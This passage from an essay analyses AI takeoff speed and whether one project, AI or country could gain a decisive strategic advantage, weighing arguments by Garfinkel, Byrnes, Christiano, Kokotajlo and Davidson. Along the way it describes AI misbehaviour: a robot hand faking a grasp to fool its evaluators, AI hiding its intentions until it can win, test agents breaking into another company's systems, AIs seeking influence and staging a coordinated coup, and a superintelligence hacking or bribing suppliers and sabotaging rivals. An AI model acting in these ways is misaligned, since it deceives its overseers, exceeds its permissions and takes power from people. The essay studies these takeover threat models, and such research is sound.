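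Lempel then proposed a different threshold: the moment when one system contributes more to AI progress than all other AI systems combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might extend its lead. But he said that some large jump must already have happened for one system to outweigh all the rest, so a feedback loop cannot by itself explain how one project got so far ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise says that one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, and finds that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in technology.

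Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10 percent, though he called the number somewhat made up. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that the speedup would take two years or less.

Gradual progress would also give people practice in dealing with AI failures. Garfinkel expected less capable systems to fail in smaller ways first, including by deceiving their developers. He mentioned a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Lempel raised the objection that a sufficiently clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Garfinkel replied that clumsier attempts at deception should show up earlier, among the many weaker systems already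 in use. He admitted that people can see a problem coming and still handle it badly, and gave climate change as an example.

One project might still win even if progress is smooth. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion, a participant asked Garfinkel whether a gap of a few months between the first two groups to build powerful AI might be enough. He answered that the smoother progress is, the harder it is to tell a story in which one group gets far ahead, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

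### Byrnes's defence of the brain in a box

Garfinkel complained in 2020 that hardly anyone had written out the case for a sudden jump. Steven Byrnes wrote one in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain, and doesn't think today's language models will ever become superintelligent. He thinks this other kind of AI will look unimportant until shortly before it surpasses everyone.

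Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models cannot, Byrnes expects that reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a scenario which assumes that language models continue to improve, allots millions of person-years to the same step. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. He expects the new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less, probably before anyone has sold it as a product.

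He reasons that language models get useful abilities early by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself and would struggle for a long time to match what language models already do. But an algorithm that can reach human understanding unaided should be able to go beyond it with little extra work. He compares it to AlphaZero, which taught itself board games and needed much more work to reach the level of a skilled human than to go far past it.

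Byrnes also answers Christiano. Before AI reaches human level, developers could use faster hardware, more copies or larger models to make up for other weaknesses, which would make progress more gradual. But Byrnes argues that for progress to stay slow, something must be hard to improve even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot see what that would be.

Commenters replied that a less efficient version, running in a large data centre, should come first and could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. One added that evolution builds brains through small changes that are each useful, so early versions should be useful too. Byrnes replied that these partial versions would still be worse than language models, so nobody would notice them. That is possible, but his estimate of at most 30 person-years depends on researchers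 having found nearly every important component before the system first stands out, and he gives little evidence for that.

If he is right, we can infer almost nothing about what comes next from smooth progress in language models. A decisive strategic advantage would also be hard to prevent, because each big step in ability would create opportunities to gain money and power that weaker AI had missed. However, he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. The first group would therefore have to act quickly or keep its method secret.

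To explain why a simple idea might go undiscovered despite great rewards, Byrnes pointed out that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof that month, which he found with the company's language model, Claude. Byrnes's general point about hidden ideas still stands, but his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, now looks wrong.

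### How smooth progress has been

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons* had put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted that it would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

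At least for language models, the evidence supports smooth expansion over the brain in a box. Companies have used and sold weaker systems at every stage, and the systems' abilities have risen through many intermediate levels. METR also found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research. This shows that AI can be moderately good at improving AI without causing an intelligence explosion within a month, although nobody yet knows how long this stage will last.

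How smooth a trend looks depends on the scale, and even a steady trend can end in a jump. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that existing measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size. The same improvement can look small on one benchmark and large on another. Garfinkel said in 2020 that if human labor became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. By that standard, full automation before 2030 would count against his view even if METR's curve stayed smooth.

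Christiano's economic prediction has much less support so far. World output is still growing at roughly 3 percent a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo thought this combination of rapid technical progress and ordinary growth was possible. It also fits one part of the brain-in-a-box picture, that the wider economy will have changed little when the strongest AI arrives.

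It does not refute Christiano, because neither of the doublings in his test has happened. But if output started growing by 19 percent a year in January 2027, the four-year doubling would not be complete until the end of 2030. Anyone who expects AI to double the world economy within a single year before then should expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, however smoothly the technology improves.

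Garfinkel's expectation of smaller failures has held up better. The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI* that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Whether such warnings lead to fixes that still work on much stronger systems remains untested. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that they would even produce a sensible reaction, noting that governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic.

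## Kokotajlo's reply that a gradual takeoff can still give one project control, and his correction of it

Gradual progress would not by itself stop one project from taking control, because even a short lead could be a large advantage when all projects are advancing quickly. Sotala pointed out in 2016 that a sudden takeoff is sufficient for a DSA but not necessary. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, made a fuller case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which AI Impacts republished.

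Kokotajlo assumed a prediction he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would become able to take over the world. He mainly worried about an AI with its own aims inside the leading project. People who controlled their AI might choose not to use such power, or might use it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on rival projects.

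### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo starts by claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies adopted iron-hulled steamships. He expresses the idea in Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, and Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910.

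If technology advances ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 years did before. At a hundred times the speed, the same change takes a little under four months. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly have one.

Kokotajlo also answered the objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world. In his model, each project can use every public idea plus the ideas it has found and kept to itself. The project with the most private ideas therefore has more ideas to work with than any other, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. Because ideas also help a project find more ideas, he expected the leader to pull further ahead.

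This works only if the project keeps its hoard private. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and successful spying would be only a little more common than they are now, because projects would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. He also didn't expect the pressure to earn money to rise 10 to 100 times. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time and kept operating. Britain had failed to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy was much worse at keeping secrets than one company.

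In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and loses half the lead to spies, leaks and sales. He says the remaining six months are worth 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. This looks like an arithmetic error, since six months at 10 to 100 times that pace are worth 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

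### The objections in the comments

One commenter objected that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would lose the foreign trade that supplied its war industry, and that the Europe of 1910 could not make enough fuel and steel to make up for the loss. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe first and use the industry there. This is mostly a weakness in the thought experiment, because a country that had really got 30 years ahead by 1910 would have built up its suppliers along the way.

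The same commenter gave a better example, Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there in 2001 were left over from a war that ended in 1989, and the United States still suffered a political defeat despite having every material advantage. An army can be far ahead of its enemy and still fail to gain lasting control, and a DSA requires an advantage large enough to give control.

Christiano objected that a project that hoards its innovations cannot keep up with projects that trade. Companies often use one another's private innovations through trade, and they also need computers, energy and factories from the rest of the economy. He argued that once AI is valuable enough to transform that economy, projects that sell it will grow radically faster than one that only uses it in-house.

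Kokotajlo answered that a hoarder could pay for what it needs with investors' money. But he later realized that in an economy growing that fast, the people rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be poor the next compared with those funding its rivals. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole AI industry and giving the money to one secret project, whose budget would then grow along with the industry's sales.

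Another commenter thought a company could earn money while hoarding by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. If so, Christiano's objection is much weaker. How well this works depends on how much customers can learn from the AI's output.

The commenter also objected that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which were already a sizable part of the world. A company that spends a billion dollars a year is only about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so the commenter thought most of the question was how it would grow as large as a great power. Kokotajlo agreed that he should think more about how the necessary lead depends on size. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have conquered the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

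Christiano accepted that a large state might manage it. He wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerates. Much of their disagreement was therefore about companies.

### Two ways to measure a lead

In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained what he had come to regard as his big mistake, which none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused the number of ideas a rival lacks with the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. When everyone finds ideas faster, a rival needs less time to find the same number of ideas.

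If the world finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. If the world starts finding 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead. The table continues the example. Its last column shows the case where the leader finds and hoards 10 percent of all new ideas, its rivals publish everything and nothing leaks.

| New ideas per year | Value of a 300-idea lead | Lead needed for a DSA | The needed lead in ideas | Time to close the gap |
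|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 | 270 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 | 27 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03 years | 0.3 years | 3,000 | 2.7 years |

As progress speeds up, the necessary lead and the leader's actual lead shrink in years at the same rate. The necessary lead is 3,000 ideas at any speed, so the leader is still 2,700 ideas short. The 2019 argument seemed to work because Kokotajlo let the necessary lead shrink in years while keeping the leader's lead at the same number of years.

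That would be correct if every project hoarded everything. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Likewise, the leading project's lead in time would stay the same, and the project would get a DSA as soon as that lead became enough.

But if the leading project finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

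A reader told Kokotajlo that the mistake changed only the details, not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a DSA, but he thought the corrected argument supported almost the opposite conclusion, because a DSA becomes less likely the more widely research is spread. Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo said maybe, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky".

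The last column of the table suggests that Kokotajlo's reply can survive his correction at the highest speeds. When everyone speeds up, the leader also adds to its hoard of ideas faster, and 2.7 years could fit within a soft takeoff. But the leader gets there that quickly only if it keeps all of those ideas secret.

### How long secrets would have to last

Kokotajlo's model has no rate of leakage, but one is easy to add. The hoard stops growing when secrets leak as fast as the leader finds new ones. Its size is then the number of new secrets per year multiplied by how many years the average secret lasts. At the original pace, a leader that finds ten secrets a year and keeps each for three years ends up with about 30.

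If progress becomes a hundred times as fast and secrets still last three years, the leader finds 1,000 secrets a year and its hoard rises toward 3,000, the number a DSA requires in this example. If leaks also become a hundred times as fast, the average secret lasts 11 days and the hoard remains at 30.

The argument is much weaker at the slow end of Kokotajlo's range. If progress were ten times as fast, a project that makes 10 percent of the discoveries would have to keep its secrets for 30 years on average. A project that makes 30 percent would have to keep them for ten years, or for one year if progress were a hundred times as fast. This gives some support to a possibility Kokotajlo left open in 2021. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff of several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a DSA.

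It is hard to predict whether leaks will keep pace with technology. A commenter on the 2021 review argued that they might not, because leaking and spying depend largely on social life, which may speed up less. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought a DSA was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he could not tell whether the effect was strong enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads. In 2019 he had acknowledged that new AI tools might make spying easier.

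*AI 2027* describes a case in between. The leading American company begins three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Chinese spies steal one of its most advanced models in February 2027, but that autumn the Chinese project is still about two months behind, partly because it has less computing power and partly because the American company has kept improving its models since the theft.

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, estimates that at the speeds in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would mean about a millionfold difference in effective computing power. This measure counts better software as well as more chips. He compares the difference to having perhaps a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. These figures depend on software improving as explosively as it does in the scenario.

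### Small groups that captured large ones

Kokotajlo also thought he and Christiano might have been talking past each other about companies. He imagined a corporation gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, along with "some skullduggery", rather than fighting the government. He usually supposed that the corporation's own AI systems had already taken it over.

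Kokotajlo's favorite precedent is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and ruled the region within three years. He also cites Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of key ports around the Indian Ocean. He thinks the conquerors had better weapons, though not overwhelmingly better, and were unusually good at making alliances and deceiving opponents. An AI with similar advantages might start out much weaker than the rest of the world and still win.

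Critics replied that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three histories of the conquests. He is right that disease did not help Afonso. The claim about weapons is more doubtful, since one military historian puts the Aztecs and Incas thousands of years behind Europe and Asia in military technology. Cortés also relied on many thousands of local allies, and the Spanish crown soon took the government of Mexico from him.

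The East India Company is a closer parallel to an AI company. It was a private business, and it captured a rich state, Bengal, largely by exploiting the state's divisions. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive persuaded Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal's ruler, to change sides, and the company won the battle of Plassey. It later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Kokotajlo himself brought up Japan as a counterexample. It was far behind the Western powers in the 1850s, but it modernized its army and economy and kept its independence. He thinks the Japanese were not at a similar disadvantage in diplomacy and strategy. Governments today seem more like Japan than like the Aztecs in this respect, because they know about the leading AI companies and can regulate them. These advantages protect them less if AI systems become much better than officials at politics.

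### Losing control without a single winner

By 2021 Kokotajlo was thinking less about DSAs and more about points of no return, which could come some time before a takeover. If a government depends on AI systems that it cannot understand or replace, it may already have lost its chance to act, even though its officials are still in office.

At the time, he thought the most plausible disaster was a version of one that Christiano described in 2019. In Christiano's account, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems, some of which seek influence for themselves. These systems behave well as long as people can correct them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes many of them fail at once, and people cannot regain control.

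Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. Kokotajlo considers the phrase a euphemism for powerful AI systems deciding it is time to defect, forming a coalition and launching a coup against the people in charge.

Ten evenly matched companies could each supply some of the systems that revolt, so the critics' arguments about leads and trade give little reassurance. But the scenario does require systems built by competing companies to turn against people at about the same time, and either share enough aims to cooperate or cause enough damage without cooperating.

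### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In work for Forethought in 2025, Davidson examined whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, producing more than everyone else combined without conquering anyone. He thought it plausible for the United States. In their discussion afterwards, Kokotajlo went further, arguing that at the speeds in *AI 2027*, China or perhaps even Israel could do it with a six-month lead, provided there was no war or trade embargo.

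Kokotajlo answers the problem of trade by arguing that the leader would trade and still win. It could sell drugs, games and software designed by its superintelligence, and spend the money on raw materials, labor and factories for robots. It would keep its best AI and sell only the second best. Once the robots could build more robots and factories without outside help, the leader would no longer need the rest of the world's money.

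Davidson replied that this requires physical industry to grow extremely fast. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's useful industrial capital and everyone else's stays the same. It has to triple its capital to match the rest of the world combined, which takes less than five months if its capital doubles every three months. A country with half a percent of the total has to grow its capital about 200-fold, which takes almost two years at the same rate. A six-month lead is therefore enough for the larger country but much too short for the smaller one. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether industry could double that quickly so soon after a software explosion.

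He also pointed out that other companies have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. It could refuse a bad offer from the leading project, wait six months and deal with the second-placed one. Foreign governments could also tax whatever the leader produced on their territory.

Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or hire its suppliers to build the machines. Davidson answered that ASML keeps important data on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads, and that working with its suppliers instead would still delay the leader by months. He considered sabotage the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side. If the leader could stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, ASML would have no better partner to wait for. But the leader would then no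 longer be winning by growth alone, and attacking another country's AI projects could provoke a nuclear-armed state.

### Leaks and sales in 2026

In 2019, Kokotajlo expected leaks to depend mainly on people. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a different kind of leak. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

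Even if distillation is only one factor, it weakens the idea that a company can sell its AI and keep the technology to itself. A rival needs only access to the model, not a spy, and can use software to collect millions of answers, so leaks of this kind could speed up along with AI. But distillation copies how a released model behaves and reveals much less about how the leader trained it or what the leader has not released, so it probably reduces the leader's advantage in products more than in research.

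A leading company could protect itself by selling less, but it would give up a great deal of money. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune (November 2026) cited a securities filing in which Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, but still an operating loss. The filing also listed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would give up roughly $68 billion a year if it stopped selling altogether, whereas DeepMind lost around $1 billion in 2019.

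This supports Christiano's view that a project with valuable technology has to trade to keep up. It is less relevant to a company that sells its older models and keeps the newest for its own research, or to a state that funds a secret project through taxes. So far, AI has also sped up progress less than Kokotajlo had in mind, making even Anthropic's progress only about 1.7 times as fast.
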